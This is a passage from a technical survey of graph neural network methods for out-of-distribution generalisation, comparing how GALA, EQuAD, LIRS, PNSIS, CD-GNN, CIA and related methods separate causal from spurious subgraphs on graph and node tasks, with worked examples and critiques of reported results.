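Strong discriminators cause a different problem. If the discriminator gives the true environment a probability of 0.6, the gradient on that environment's raw score has size 0.4. At a probability of 0.99, it is only 0.01, so the selector receives almost no signal just when the base is easiest to detect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training*, explain that a poor discriminator gives an inaccurate estimate, while a nearly perfect one gives a vanishing gradient. They also find, in a simplified model, that updating both networks simultaneously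 is not guaranteed to converge, but alternating the updates can converge if the learning rate is small enough. The delayed start in LECI's faster schedule reduces the problem, but the schedule still updates all the networks together.

Their remedy is to smooth the environment labels. With three environments, the target might be 0.9 for the recorded environment and 0.05 for each other one, which discourages extreme confidence. On a molecular dataset with 120,084 scaffolds as environments, averaging fewer than four molecules each, smoothing improved DANN's test score by 3.13 points. On images where only 20% of the environment labels were correct, it improved accuracy by more than 5 points.

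Smoothing makes training more robust, but it cannot restore information lost through wrong labels. If one in five graphs in the motif-and-base example had the wrong environment label, the two recorded groups would have base reliabilities of 92% and 83% instead of 95% and 80%. The conditional signal would fall from 0.027 to 0.009 nats, and $\lambda_E$ would have to be about three times as large to have the same effect.

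## Learning the spurious part first and removing it

LECI requires an environment label for every graph. Several methods avoid this by first training a model to capture the spurious part, then training a second model to find what the first one misses. DisC does something similar within a single training run, using a loss that concentrates on easy cues. Practitioners can inspect a separate first model, but every later step depends on whether that model has learned the spurious part.

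### GALA and its assistant's mistakes

GALA, the method of Chen and colleagues, builds on CIGA, which fails when graphs with the same label have a base in common more often than a motif. It works in three steps:

1. An ordinary GNN, the assistant, learns to predict the label from the whole graph.
2. Its predictions divide the training graphs into those it gets right, $G^p$, and those it gets wrong, $G^n$.
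3. CIGA's featuriser and classifier then train with the usual contrastive loss but with pairs chosen by CNC's rule. Positives have the same label and a different assistant prediction, and negatives the reverse.

CNC compares whole inputs, whereas GALA compares the subgraphs that the featuriser $g$ selects. The formal objective is

$$\max_{f_c,\,g}\; I(\hat G_c; Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g \in \arg\max_{|\hat G_c^p| \le s_c} I(\hat G_c^p; \hat G_c^n \mid Y)$$

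where $\hat G_c^p$ and $\hat G_c^n$ are the subgraphs selected from a graph in each group. The accompanying theorem assumes that all causal subgraphs have size $s_c$. It also needs the assistant to split the graphs in a suitable way, which pooled data cannot confirm.

In the pooled motif-and-base data, a well-trained assistant predicts from the base and classifies 87.5% of graphs correctly. As with CNC, positive pairs then always differ in base but share a motif 74.5% of the time, so the contrastive loss favours the motif.

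However, the assistant gets only one graph in eight wrong. A set of 16 graphs with the same label has a 12% chance of containing no errors, which leaves no positive pairs. Chen and colleagues therefore upsample the rarer group, repeating its graphs during training.

GALA scored 72.50% on three-class graphs with a motif strength of 0.7 and a base strength of 0.9, compared with 43.62% for CIGA and 42.73% for ordinary training. On the two-class coloured digits, it reached 68.94%, slightly above the upper-bound reference. On six drug-affinity datasets, its gains over ordinary training were much smaller, at 0.8 to 3.8 points of AUC.

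### Adding redundant information

Halder and colleagues keep GALA's contrastive pairs and add a term based on partial information decomposition. This technique divides what two variables jointly reveal about the label into four non-negative amounts:

$$I(Y; G_c, G_s) = \text{Uni}(Y{:}G_c|G_s) + \text{Uni}(Y{:}G_s|G_c) + \text{Red}(Y{:}G_c,G_s) + \text{Syn}(Y{:}G_c,G_s)$$

Redundancy, Red, is the information about the label that both parts contain. Each Uni term is the information that only one part contains, and synergy, Syn, is the information that appears only when both parts are known. The definition of redundancy is

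$$\text{Red}(Y{:}G_c,G_s) = I(Y;G_c) - \min_Q I_Q(Y;G_c \mid G_s)$$

where $Q$ ranges over all joint distributions that preserve the relation between the label and each part separately.

In the pooled motif-and-base data, one such $Q$ makes the motif a noisy copy of the base. The minimum is then zero, so all 0.39 bits that the motif carries about the label are redundant. The base has 0.07 bits of unique information, and the remaining 0.18 of the 0.64 bits are synergy.

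The method, RIG (redundancy-guided invariant graph learning), maximises

$$I(Y;\hat G_c) + \text{Red}(Y{:}\hat G_c,\hat G_s)$$

subject to GALA's constraint. Redundancy replaces the term $I(\hat G_s;Y)$ in CIGAv2, which also rewards information that only the remainder contains.

After a warm-up with ordinary training, RIG alternates between two steps. With the mask frozen, two encoders learn to produce the same output from $\hat G_c$ and $\hat G_s$, while a classifier learns to predict the label from the output for $\hat G_s$. This estimates a lower bound on the redundancy. RIG then freezes these components and updates the mask, the main encoder and the main classifier to minimise

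$$\text{CE}(Y,\hat Y_c) + \lambda_2\,\text{CE}(Y,\hat Y_s) + \lambda_3 L_{\text{con}}$$

where $\hat Y_c$ and $\hat Y_s$ are the predictions from the two parts.

The redundancy term does not determine which part is causal. In the pooled example, the objective is 0.78 bits if $\hat G_c$ is the motif, 0.85 if it is the base and 0.64 if it is the whole graph. The term therefore discourages keeping the whole graph, but only the assistant's pairs can favour the motif over the base. The term also does not prevent the contamination that affects CIGAv2 when half of a base is enough to recognise the base. In environment B, the correct split scores 0.67 bits and the contaminated one 0.82, because the half-base in $\hat G_c$ is fully redundant with the other half.

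The measured gains are also small. Across 11 datasets, RIG scored at most 1.7 points higher than GALA in Halder and colleagues' own runs, and GALA scored slightly higher on two.

### When the assistant learns the causal part

GALA and RIG both assume that the assistant model makes its mistakes on graphs where the base is misleading. In environment B alone, a well-trained assistant relies on the motif instead of the base, and the contrastive loss then favours the base, as it does for CNC.

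Chen and colleagues argue that GALA still works in this situation because the assistant will learn both kinds of feature and the true causal subgraph will still maximise the objective. This cannot hold if the assistant's predictions follow the motif exactly, because no positive pair then shares a motif. GALA did reach high accuracy in their experiments when the motif was stronger. With a motif strength of 0.8, it scored 84.27% at a base strength of 0.6 and 83.65% at 0.7. But the same type of subgraph-selecting network reached 83.84% and 83.05% with ordinary training alone, so the contrastive pairs added little. GALA did no harm in these settings, but the results do not show that its pairs identified the motif.

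A practitioner with environment labels for even a few hundred graphs can check the assistant before using it by comparing its accuracy in A and B, since only an assistant that relies on the motif is equally accurate in both.

### EQuAD: a first model trained without labels

Training the first model without labels also avoids this failure, because it then no longer matters which part predicts the labels better. *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with EQuAD (encoding, quantifying and decorrelation).

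**Encoding.** A GNN learns by the infomax principle, which maximises the average mutual information between a graph's vector $h_G$ and the vectors $h_i$ of its nodes:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_G\left[\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} I(h_i; h_G)\right]$$

Since every node counts equally, the graph vector mostly represents whichever part has more nodes. Yao and colleagues prove that it contains only spurious features if

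$$\frac{|G_s|}{|G_c|} > \frac{\delta_r}{\delta_l}$$

Here $\delta_l$ and $\delta_r$ are the smallest and largest differences between the information a node's vector contains about its own part and about the other part. If these were 0.2 and 0.6 bits, a house motif with 5 nodes would need a base with more than 15 nodes. The theorem also assumes that the two hidden factors have equal entropy.

In the quantifying step, simple classifiers learn to predict the label from these graph vectors. Their output $s_i$ shows how strongly the spurious part of graph $i$ predicts each class. EQuAD collects vectors from several architectures and training stages and gives more weight to the vectors whose classifiers do worst on the validation set. This weighting only makes sense if the spurious correlation differs between the training and validation data.

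**Decorrelation.** A new GNN trains from scratch to minimise

$$\text{CE}(Y,\hat Y) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,s_{ij}\ln \hat s_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{1 - s_{ij}^\gamma}{\gamma}$$

where $\hat s_{ij}$ is the new network's own probability for class $j$ (shown here for a single set of targets).

Yao and colleagues justify the second term with a class in which half of the graphs have the target (0.9, 0.1) and the other half (0.1, 0.9). They conclude that the best prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which is true only if the network cannot tell the two halves apart. A network that detects the base can match every target, which lowers the unweighted loss from 0.69 to 0.33 nats, so training on this term would teach it the shortcut. The weights may prevent this. If each class has its own weight, as the formula indicates, then at $\gamma = 0.5$ the target (0.9, 0.1) effectively becomes (0.40,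 0.60), which pushes the network away from the class associated with the base.

The experiments support the first step. On the three-class graphs with FIIF bias, a classifier retrained on the infomax vectors had a test accuracy below 40%, where guessing gives 33%. The full method, EQuAD, was the most accurate at all four bias levels. As the bias rose from 0.33 to 0.90, its accuracy fell from 74.61% to 69.47%. CIGA's accuracy fell much further, from 72.91% to 58.87%. GALA's fell by about as much as EQuAD's, from 66.96% to 62.07%.

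The next table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets, on the graphs from the GALA paper where the base is the stronger cue.

| Method and source of the result | Motif 0.8, base 0.9 | Motif 0.7, base 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| GALA, Chen and colleagues | 76.42 (3.53) | 72.50 (1.06) |
| GALA, Halder and colleagues | 76.51 (1.93) | 64.44 (4.83) |
| GALA without upsampling, Yao and colleagues | 62.25 (3.71) | 49.65 (3.93) |
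| EQuAD, Yao and colleagues | 75.81 (0.51) | 71.95 (1.41) |
| RIG, Halder and colleagues | 77.82 (1.78) | 65.56 (4.49) |

Yao and colleagues removed upsampling from GALA to make the comparison fair, but EQuAD kept its weights, which serve the same purpose as upsampling. With upsampling, GALA did about as well as EQuAD in its original paper. The table also suggests that much of GALA's benefit depends on having enough examples in each batch that the assistant model gets wrong.

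Results on real molecules are less consistent. Yao and colleagues found that EQuAD beat ordinary training on all eight of their datasets. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested it again on 11 molecular and text benchmarks in *Improving Graph Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Causality*, and it did worse than ordinary training on ten. On a drug-affinity dataset split by scaffold, which both papers include, EQuAD's AUC was 69.78% against 68.79% for ordinary training in the first paper, and 64.48% against 70.03% in the second.

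EQuAD assumes that the spurious part is larger than the causal part, rather than making an assumption about which part is more predictive, and pooled data cannot test either assumption. If the base were causal and the motif spurious, the infomax model would still capture the larger base, and the decorrelation step would then discourage the model from using the causal part. Causal parts can be large, as with the ten-carbon ring systems that Miao and colleagues mention, which make some molecules insoluble.

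### LIRS and the causal features that other methods miss

A method can avoid the base and still learn too little of the causal part, as the network for the protein ADRB2 did when it relied on the amine alone. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Learning Graph Invariance by Harnessing Spuriosity* that methods which search directly for invariant features tend to make this mistake. Once a few such features predict the training labels well, finding the rest would improve those predictions only slightly.

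They tested this on graphs with three causal motifs attached to one base. From the test graphs that a network classified correctly, they removed two of the motifs at random and measured the change in the predicted probability. A network that had learned all three motifs should still recognise the remaining one, so the probability should change little. Across two levels of bias, the distance of the observed changes from zero was 0.15 to 0.16 for their own method, LIRS, compared with 0.21 to 0.22 for GIL, 0.25 to 0.26 for GREA, 0.31 to 0.32 for VREx (which penalises differences in loss between environments) and 0.32 to 0.36 for IRM.

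The test has two weaknesses. A network that added up evidence from all three motifs would lose confidence when two disappeared, even though it had learned every one. A network that relied on the base would barely react, so it would look better than it is. Yao and colleagues respond to the second weakness by showing that LIRS was also the most accurate at bias levels from 0.4 to 0.9. Their comparison of probability changes did not include ordinary training, so it does not show that the invariance penalties caused the loss.

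In a second experiment, each class had two motifs. Half of the training graphs contained both, while test graphs contained only one. At a bias of 0.9, LIRS reached 71.29%, GREA 69.85%, EQuAD 69.79% and ordinary training 63.78%. LIRS's lead over GREA is only about 1.3 standard errors.

LIRS follows EQuAD's order of work but changes two of the steps. It first uses GSAT to estimate the causal subgraph and then trains the spurious model with a biased version of infomax:

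$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_G\left[\frac{1}{|G|}\left(\sum_{i \in \hat G_s} I(h_i;h_G) - \sum_{i \in \hat G_c} I(h_i;h_G)\right)\right]$$

The minus sign penalizes the graph vector for representing causal nodes, so the causal part no longer has to be small. LIRS applies this version only to graphs where removing $\hat G_c$ lowers the predicted probability by more than a set threshold, and uses plain infomax for the rest. But the threshold cannot detect when GSAT has mistaken the spurious part for the causal one. If GSAT selects the base because its predictions depend on the base, removing the base will also lower the probability sharply. The biased objective then suppresses the base, and the model meant to learn spurious features learns the motif instead.

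The second change addresses bases that are equally common in every class, because a classifier trained to predict labels learns nothing useful about them. LIRS groups the spurious vectors into clusters within each class and uses a linear classifier to turn the cluster labels into soft targets. The main network then trains on the label and on a weighted loss for predicting these targets. As printed, this loss still rewards the network for keeping information about the clusters, since weighting a whole graph does not change the best prediction for it. According to the theorem, suitable settings remove the spurious features, but it is not clear from the formula how.

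LIRS scored 74.95% on the size split of GOOD-Motif, compared with 60.23% for the best competitor, OOD-GCL, 59.72% for EQuAD and 51.74% for ordinary training. The paper's headline figure of 25.50% is the relative improvement over EQuAD, while the lead over OOD-GCL is 14.7 percentage points. On the base split, LIRS led its closest competitor by only 1.9 points (75.51% against 73.64%). LECI, which uses environment labels, reached 84.56% on the base split and 71.43% on the size split in its own paper.

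Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DivIL*, study the same loss of features under the name over-invariance. If $Z^c$ is the full set of invariant features, a subset $O^c$ is over-invariant when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[Y \mid O^c] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[Y \mid Z^c], \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[Y \mid O^c] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[Y \mid Z^c]$$

Two functional groups might each be enough to make a molecule active but always occur together in the training data. A network that detects only one of them then fails on test molecules that contain only the other.

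In simulations, Wang and colleagues found that IRM and VREx responded much less to some invariant features than to others. The features had the same average signal but different amounts of noise, so even an ideal classifier would use them unequally. The uneven response is therefore not necessarily a harmful loss of invariant features.

Their remedy adds a label-free contrastive loss to an existing method:

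$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{inv}} + \beta L_{\text{ucl}}$$

For $L_{\text{ucl}}$, DivIL randomly drops edges or nodes from a graph, pulls the vectors of the original and altered versions together, and pushes the vectors of other graphs away. The printed formula lacks a minus sign and would do the reverse. In this loss, DivIL also sets the first part of each vector to zero to encourage more varied features. Adding DivIL to CIGA raised accuracy on the three-class graphs at a bias of 0.90 from 59.64% to 66.85% with a GCN, but only from 52.14% to 52.54% with a GIN. On six drug datasets, it added 0.4 to 1.8 points.

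DivIL uses label-free training to recover causal detail, while EQuAD and LIRS use it to capture the spurious part. The objectives differ, but both can preserve the base because neither uses the label. DivIL therefore depends on $L_{\text{inv}}$ to keep the base out.

### Using the spurious part at test time

Removing the spurious part also discards information that may be useful in the new environment. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Invariance and Spuriousity for Graph Out-of-Distribution*, put it back after training. Their method, PNSIS, looks for a causal subgraph that is both sufficient and necessary for the label. An OH group alone would not be sufficient to separate molecules with OH from molecules with COOH, for instance, because COOH contains OH. PNSIS then combines the predictions from the two parts:

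$$\text{logit}\,P(Y \mid G_c,G_s) = \text{logit}\,P(Y \mid G_c) + \text{logit}\,P(Y \mid G_s) - \text{logit}\,P(Y)$$

where $\text{logit}\,p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The second term must come from the test environment, where there are no labels. PNSIS therefore uses the causal classifier to assign provisional labels to the test graphs, and trains another classifier to predict them from the spurious parts. If this classifier gives the first class a probability $q$, and the causal classifier is right on a share $a_1$ of that class and $a_0$ of the other, the corrected probability is

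$$P(Y=1 \mid G_s) = \frac{q + a_0 - 1}{a_0 + a_1 - 1}$$

In the motif-and-base example, the base matches the true label in 10% of test graphs and the provisional label, which follows the motif, in 22%. The correction gives (0.22 + 0.85 − 1)/0.70 = 0.10, which is the true rate. The base is then strong evidence for the opposite class, with log-odds of 2.20 versus 1.73 for the motif. The combined classifier scores 90%, compared with 85% for the motif alone. It would have scored 10% if it had kept the relation between base and label from the training data.

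This is safe only if four conditions hold. The causal classifier must use the causal part, its error rates must be the same in the new environment, and there must be enough unlabelled test graphs to estimate the new relation. The two parts must also be independent given the label, which is true under the covariate and PIIF diagrams but generally not under FIIF. Suppose that, under FIIF, a motif matches the label in 85% of graphs and the base follows the motif in 95%. When both indicate the same class, the formula gives that class a probability of 96% instead of the correct 85%, because it counts the same evidence twice.

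In an ablation on four molecular datasets, Chen and colleagues found that PNSIS did worse without the spurious predictions. These datasets have no known causal subgraph, so the gain from including them could also come from causal pieces that the first extractor missed.

Xu and colleagues question the division into causal and spurious parts itself. They point out that a barbiturate's active core is not enough to make it work as a drug, because side groups influence whether it reaches its target. Their preliminary tests also suggest that existing methods often do not separate the two parts in real molecules at all. On an HIV dataset split by scaffold, LECI gave all 166,694 edges in the test graphs the same weight, 0.7068. On the same dataset, the part CIGA identified as causal and the remainder predicted the labels equally well, each with a loss of 0.1035.

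This is good evidence that the splits failed, but weaker evidence that labels depend on the environment. CIGA's second version trains the remainder to predict the label nearly as well as the causal part, so the two should have similar losses. And if a side group helps determine whether a drug works, it belongs in the causal subgraph by definition.

DEROG predicts a provisional label and uses it with the graph to infer a vector for the environment. It then computes each node's relevance from these, and the final classifier uses all of this information. On the HIV scaffold test, DEROG reached an AUC of 76.87%, compared with 72.50% for LECI and 72.01% for ordinary training. Replacing the environment vector with random noise lowered the AUC to 69.36%. But that vector comes from the whole graph, so it may also contain causal information.

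DEROG computes its environment vector from a single graph, whereas PNSIS relearns the relation between the spurious part and the label from a batch of test graphs. In the motif-and-base example, almost nothing about the environment can be inferred from a single graph. If DEROG fitted the pooled training data as well as possible, it would therefore predict the label from the base and score 10% at test.

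## Applying the split to single nodes and to numerical targets

Most of the methods covered so far predict one of a few classes for a whole graph. Other tasks require predicting a label for every node of one large graph, such as the topic of each paper in a citation network, or a number, such as a molecule's solubility. Each change removes something the earlier objectives rely on.

### What changes when the examples are nodes

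A three-layer GNN predicts a node's label from everything within three steps of it, known as the node's ego-graph. In Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, each paper has about four neighbours on average. If every paper had exactly four, its ego-graph would contain up to 52 other papers. The ego-graphs of two linked papers share many nodes, so unlike two molecules, they are not independent examples.

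The overlap between ego-graphs also complicates the split, because a citation may help determine one paper's topic but be misleading for another paper two steps away. A model that gives each edge a single weight for the whole graph cannot treat that citation as causal for the first paper and spurious for the second. Using a separate mask for every ego-graph avoids this conflict but requires many more weights.

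Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) add in *CGRL* that methods for whole graphs look for a compact causal subgraph, such as a functional group. A single node may have no such subgraph, because message passing keeps mixing useful signals with those from other neighbours. They consider treating the entire ego-graph as causal too coarse. Environment labels are also scarcer, since all the nodes may come from one graph.

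### Relabelling nodes to differ from their neighbours

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inductive Subgraphs as Shortcuts* that recurring local patterns become shortcuts in heterophilic graphs, where linked nodes tend to have different labels. Fraud networks are an example, because scammers mostly contact legitimate users.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used Tree-Cycles, a synthetic dataset that combines a tree with ring motifs. All nodes in the same subgraph have identical features, and at first each node's label shows whether it belongs to the tree or to a ring. The researchers then repeatedly gave nodes labels that differed from their neighbours' and retrained three networks.

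| Share of edges joining different labels | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.098 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.960 |
| 0.250 | 0.886 | 0.897 | 0.802 |
| 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.591 | 0.569 |

An explanation method showed that the GCN still detected the ring around a relabelled node, but predicted that the node had the same label as most of the ring. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ring had become a misleading shortcut.

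However, relabelling changes the task. The graph and its features stay the same, but the label no longer records whether a node is in a ring. In an isolated ring of six identical nodes with alternating labels, a message-passing network gives every node the same prediction, so it is right on exactly three, whatever its training objective. In Tree-Cycles, the link between a ring and the tree breaks some of this symmetry, but the lower accuracy may still come largely from labels that the input does not determine. The training and test nodes also share the same relabelled graph, so relabelling does not create a cue that works in training and fails at test.

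Heterophily alone does not explain the drop either. In BA-Shapes, another of the paper's datasets, the original label of a node in a house motif depends on its position in the house. Half of the edges there also join nodes with different labels, but the GCN still scored 0.890.

Wang and colleagues also derive how one round of averaging changes the signal that separates the classes. With two balanced classes that have opposite signals, and $d$ neighbours with the same number of links as the node itself, their formula reduces to

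$$G = \frac{1 + d(2h - 1)}{d + 1}$$

where $h$ is the share of neighbours with the node's own label. For $d = 4$, the signal keeps its full strength at $h = 1$, falls to 0.2 at $h = 0.5$ and becomes −0.6 at $h = 0$. Wang and colleagues treat a lower $G$ as worse. But if $G$ is negative for every node, it only reverses the signal, and a classifier can learn to reverse it back. Averaging does the most damage when the neighbours are mixed, not when they all differ from the node.

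### CD-GNN

CD-GNN, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, learns masks for each node's neighbourhood. If $A$ contains the neighbourhood's edges and $X$ its node features, the two parts are

$$G_c = (A \odot M_a,\; X \odot M_x), \qquad G_s = (A \odot (1 - M_a),\; X \odot (1 - M_x))$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The feature mask $M_x$ closes a gap in DisC, whose causal encoder receives all the node features. Two separate GNNs then encode the parts as $z_c$ and $z_s$, and training minimises

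$$L_s + L_c + \lambda_1 L_{cf} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{HSIC}}$$

The first three terms come from DisC. $L_s$ and $L_c$ are the losses for the spurious and causal branches, and $L_{cf}$ is the counterfactual loss on shuffled spurious vectors. The last term is an HSIC penalty between the two branches' node vectors.

CD-GNN therefore inherits DisC's assumption that the easy part is spurious. Shuffling may work less well on nodes than on molecules, because two nodes in a batch can have overlapping neighbourhoods and the replacement vector may describe some of the same nodes. The HSIC term also conflicts with the paper's causal diagram, which has arrows in both directions between the causal and spurious parts. The accompanying theorem does not settle the matter, because it assumes what the method is supposed to achieve, that the trained causal branch gives the shortcut little weight.

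The table gives accuracy in per cent on seven real graphs, averaged over three runs, with CD-GNN's standard deviation in brackets.

| Graph | Edges joining different labels | GCN | Best competitor | CD-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 76% | 60.31 | 63.01 | 67.62 (3.14) |
| Squirrel | 79% | 50.24 | 50.24 | 58.98 (2.30) |
| Cornell | 88% | 48.65 | 79.28 | 72.97 (7.09) |
| Roman-empire | 94% | 34.45 | 65.28 | 65.85 (0.39) |
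| Amazon-ratings | 62% | 41.95 | 42.47 | 44.51 (2.47) |
| Computers | 23% | 64.80 | 84.47 | 88.48 (3.58) |
| Questions | 14% | 97.18 | 97.19 | 97.20 (0.02) |

CD-GNN had the highest average on six graphs, but its lead over the best competitor exceeded three standard errors only on Squirrel. On Questions, almost every method scored 97.18% with no variation between runs, which suggests that they predicted the more common class for nearly every node. The GCN's standard deviation on Computers was 19 points, so some of its runs probably failed to train properly.

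These experiments split each graph's nodes into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, without a planned distribution shift. The gains therefore show better accuracy under ordinary conditions, not resistance to a changed environment. The comparison also left out DisC, the closest earlier method.

In the ablation, removing any one of the four losses lowered accuracy. The best weights were $\lambda_1 = 10$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$. The HSIC term began to dominate training when $\lambda_2$ was 0.3 or higher, and performance fell. Memory is another limit, because a full HSIC kernel matrix for the 48,921 nodes of Questions has 2.4 billion entries.

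### Why standard invariance penalties can fail on nodes

If environment labels are available, a practitioner could instead apply a general invariance penalty such as IRM or VREx. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs*, explain why this may not work for nodes. In their main model, which matches the PIIF diagram, each node has a causal feature $X_1$ and a spurious feature $X_2$:

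$$Y = \tilde A_e^k X_1 + n_1, \qquad X_2 = \tilde A_e^m Y + n_2 + \epsilon_e$$

Multiplying by the matrix $\tilde A_e$ combines each node's value with those of its neighbours in environment $e$. The label therefore depends on causal features up to $k$ steps away. The terms $n_1$ and $n_2$ are noise, and $\epsilon_e$ changes with the environment.

Without the graph, the model becomes $Y = X_1 + n_1$ and $X_2 = Y + n_2 + \epsilon_e$, and both penalties can recover the causal feature. With the graph, the network must also learn the right number of steps. Suppose that each step multiplies the causal feature by 0.5 in one environment and by 0.8 in another, and that the label depends on two steps. The causal signal in the label is 0.25 times the original feature in the first environment and 0.64 times in the second. A network that takes only one step gets 0.5 and 0.8 times the feature, so it would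 need weights of 0.5 and 0.8, respectively, to match that signal. No single weight works in both environments, even though the network ignores $X_2$. A network that takes two steps can use a weight of 1 in every environment.

Wang and colleagues prove that IRM and VREx do not constrain the number of steps tightly enough, and that some of their solutions use $X_2$. The theorem applies to a linear network with numerical labels, and it does not show that training will find these solutions.

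Their remedy, CIA (cross-environment intra-class alignment), minimises the distance between the vectors of nodes that have the same label but come from different environments. They prove that in their model this gives the right depth and puts no weight on $X_2$, if the causal pattern of each class is the same in every environment. The result depends on how the spurious part varies. In the motif-and-base example, alignment would favour the base, because same-label pairs from A and B share the base more often than the motif.

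CIA-LRA, a second version, needs no environment labels. It aligns same-label nodes that lie within a few steps of each other, and gives each pair $i, j$ a weight proportional to

$$\frac{r^{\text{diff}}_{ij}}{d_{ij}\, r^{\text{same}}_{ij}}$$

before rescaling. Here $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps between the nodes, $r^{\text{same}}_{ij}$ is the difference in their shares of same-label neighbours, and $r^{\text{diff}}_{ij}$ adds up the differences in their shares of every other label.

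For example, two nodes of class 1 might be two steps apart. If the first has 60% of its neighbours in class 1 and 40% in class 2, and the second has 50% in class 1, 10% in class 2 and 40% in class 3, then $r^{\text{same}} = 0.1$ and $r^{\text{diff}} = 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7$, which gives a weight of 3.5. If the second node had 20% in class 1 and 80% in class 2, the weight would be only 0.5. CIA-LRA thus treats same-label neighbours as a sign of the causal part and other neighbours as a sign of the spurious part. This could fail in a fraud network, where contact with many legitimate users may be what identifies a scammer.

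Wang and colleagues tested these methods on four datasets with planned distribution shifts. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent. Covariate shift changes the inputs, and concept shift changes how the inputs relate to the label.

| Method | GAT, covariate | GAT, concept | GCN, covariate | GCN, concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.74 | 59.57 | 57.52 | 60.75 |
| IRM | 57.59 | 59.46 | 57.12 | 60.84 |
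| VREx | 58.46 | 59.83 | 57.62 | 60.98 |
| CIA | 59.68 | 60.89 | 58.38 | 61.83 |
| CIA-LRA | 61.94 | 63.03 | 59.79 | 65.31 |

IRM and VREx stayed within 0.8 points of ordinary training. CIA gained 1 to 2 points, and CIA-LRA gained 2 to 5. CIA helped the GAT more than the GCN. This fits the theory, because a GCN cannot adjust how many steps it takes.

On Cora, CIA-LRA averaged 65.42%, compared with 63.39% without its edge mask and 63.22% without $r^{\text{diff}}$. Too much alignment can also destroy the causal features. On a synthetic four-class task with a large alignment weight, CIA's accuracy fell after about 50 epochs to the 25% expected from guessing, while CIA-LRA remained accurate.

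### CIE, SCL-GNN and CGRL

Three other methods for nodes use similar causal language but impose quite different conditions.

| Method | What it separates | What it makes independent |
|---|---|---|
| CD-GNN | Edges and features of each neighbourhood | Causal and spurious vectors |
| CIE | Each node's vector, using one weight per node | The two weighted vectors |
| SCL-GNN | Nothing | Node vectors and class scores, where influence is low |
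| CGRL | Same-class and different-class components | Nothing directly; it changes distances |

*Causality and Independence Enhancement for Biased Node Classification* (CIE; Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) computes a vector $h_i$ and a weight $m_i$ for each node. The causal vector is $m_i h_i$ and the spurious vector is $(1 - m_i)h_i$. CIE penalises dependence between the two, measured by HSIC scaled to between 0 and 1. Like CAL, it also adds randomly chosen spurious vectors to the causal ones.

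This design cannot separate two features of the same node. If $h_i = (2, 4)$ and $m_i = 0.75$, the causal vector is (1.5, 3) and the spurious vector is (0.5, 1). The two always point in the same direction, so they cannot be independent if directions vary between nodes and neither vector is zero. In effect, the weights control how much each node contributes to the next round of message passing.

Chen and colleagues biased the training data by choosing nodes whose labels disagreed with their neighbours' or by deleting edges. On Cora, CIE raised a GCN's accuracy by 2.3 points without added bias, 1.8 points under the strongest label bias and 4.5 points with 80% of the edges removed. The largest gain came with both biases combined, when CIE raised GraphSAGE's accuracy from 54.50% to 66.80%. In the CD-GNN experiments, however, CIE built on a GCN scored below the plain GCN on all four graphs where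 it did not run out of memory.

**SCL-GNN.** Zhang and Dai (2026), in *SCL-GNN*, do not build two branches. They use HSIC to measure how strongly node vectors depend on the predicted class scores, and a gradient-based method to measure how much the vectors influence those scores. The loss for each node is

$$\max(0,\; \text{HSIC} - \text{importance})$$

With an HSIC of 0.8 and an importance of 0.2, the loss is 0.6. At the same HSIC, an importance of 0.9 gives a loss of zero. A shortcut that the network relies on heavily would have both a high HSIC and a high importance, so this loss could fail to penalize the most harmful cases. The network can also lower the loss by increasing the importance of a spurious feature.

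The reported accuracy is nevertheless high. On the most recent papers in Arxiv, a large citation network, SCL-GNN built on a GCN scored 60.89%, against 56.12% for CaNet, the best competitor. On the least popular items in a network of products, it scored 80.07% against 75.51%. Zhang and Dai's main comparison does not include ordinary training. It is also unclear which unlabelled nodes the method used, because the formula excludes test nodes but the introduction mentions fine-tuning on out-of-distribution samples.

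**CGRL.** Lu and colleagues divide the representation into an intra-class part $z_a$ and an inter-class part $z_r$, which they regard as spurious. One loss pulls the $z_a$ vectors of same-label nodes together. Another applies to nodes with different labels:

$$\max(0,\; \gamma - \lVert z_{r,i} - z_{r,j} \rVert)$$

It pushes their $z_r$ vectors apart until the distance reaches $\gamma$. This is an odd way to treat a spurious part, since separating $z_r$ by class makes it more informative about the label. The final classifier also uses the complete representation, so the split does not remove $z_r$ from the prediction.

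With a GCN, CGRL scored 96.90% on a shifted version of the Pubmed citation network, compared with 89.97% for CIA-LRA and 81.36% for ordinary training. On Arxiv papers from 2018 to 2020, it scored 59.45%, compared with 45.83% for ordinary training. Most of the Arxiv gain depended on a loss that reconstructs each node's neighbourhood. Removing that loss lowered accuracy to 46.77%, while removing the intra-class loss lowered it to 56.12% and removing the inter-class loss to 57.37%. But on a synthetic dataset with coloured nodes under concept shift, CGRL scored 85.29% with a GCN, 9 points below CIA-LRA.

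### Predicting numbers instead of classes

Many of the earlier objectives rely on discrete classes, which numerical targets lack. If two molecules have solubilities of −2.31 and −2.33, a class-based contrastive loss treats them as having different labels and pushes their representations apart. With precise measurements, most molecules would have no positive partner. Without classes, CAL's spurious branch also cannot be trained to predict equal class probabilities, generalised cross-entropy has no correct-class probability to use, and the errors of GALA's assistant vary in size, so its predictions cannot simply be divided into right and wrong.

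*A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (Yin, Qu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that interventions based on discrete labels cannot be adapted to regression. That conclusion is too strong for methods that recombine parts of graphs and keep the causal part's label. GREA, for example, already does this when it predicts oxygen permeability, a numerical target.

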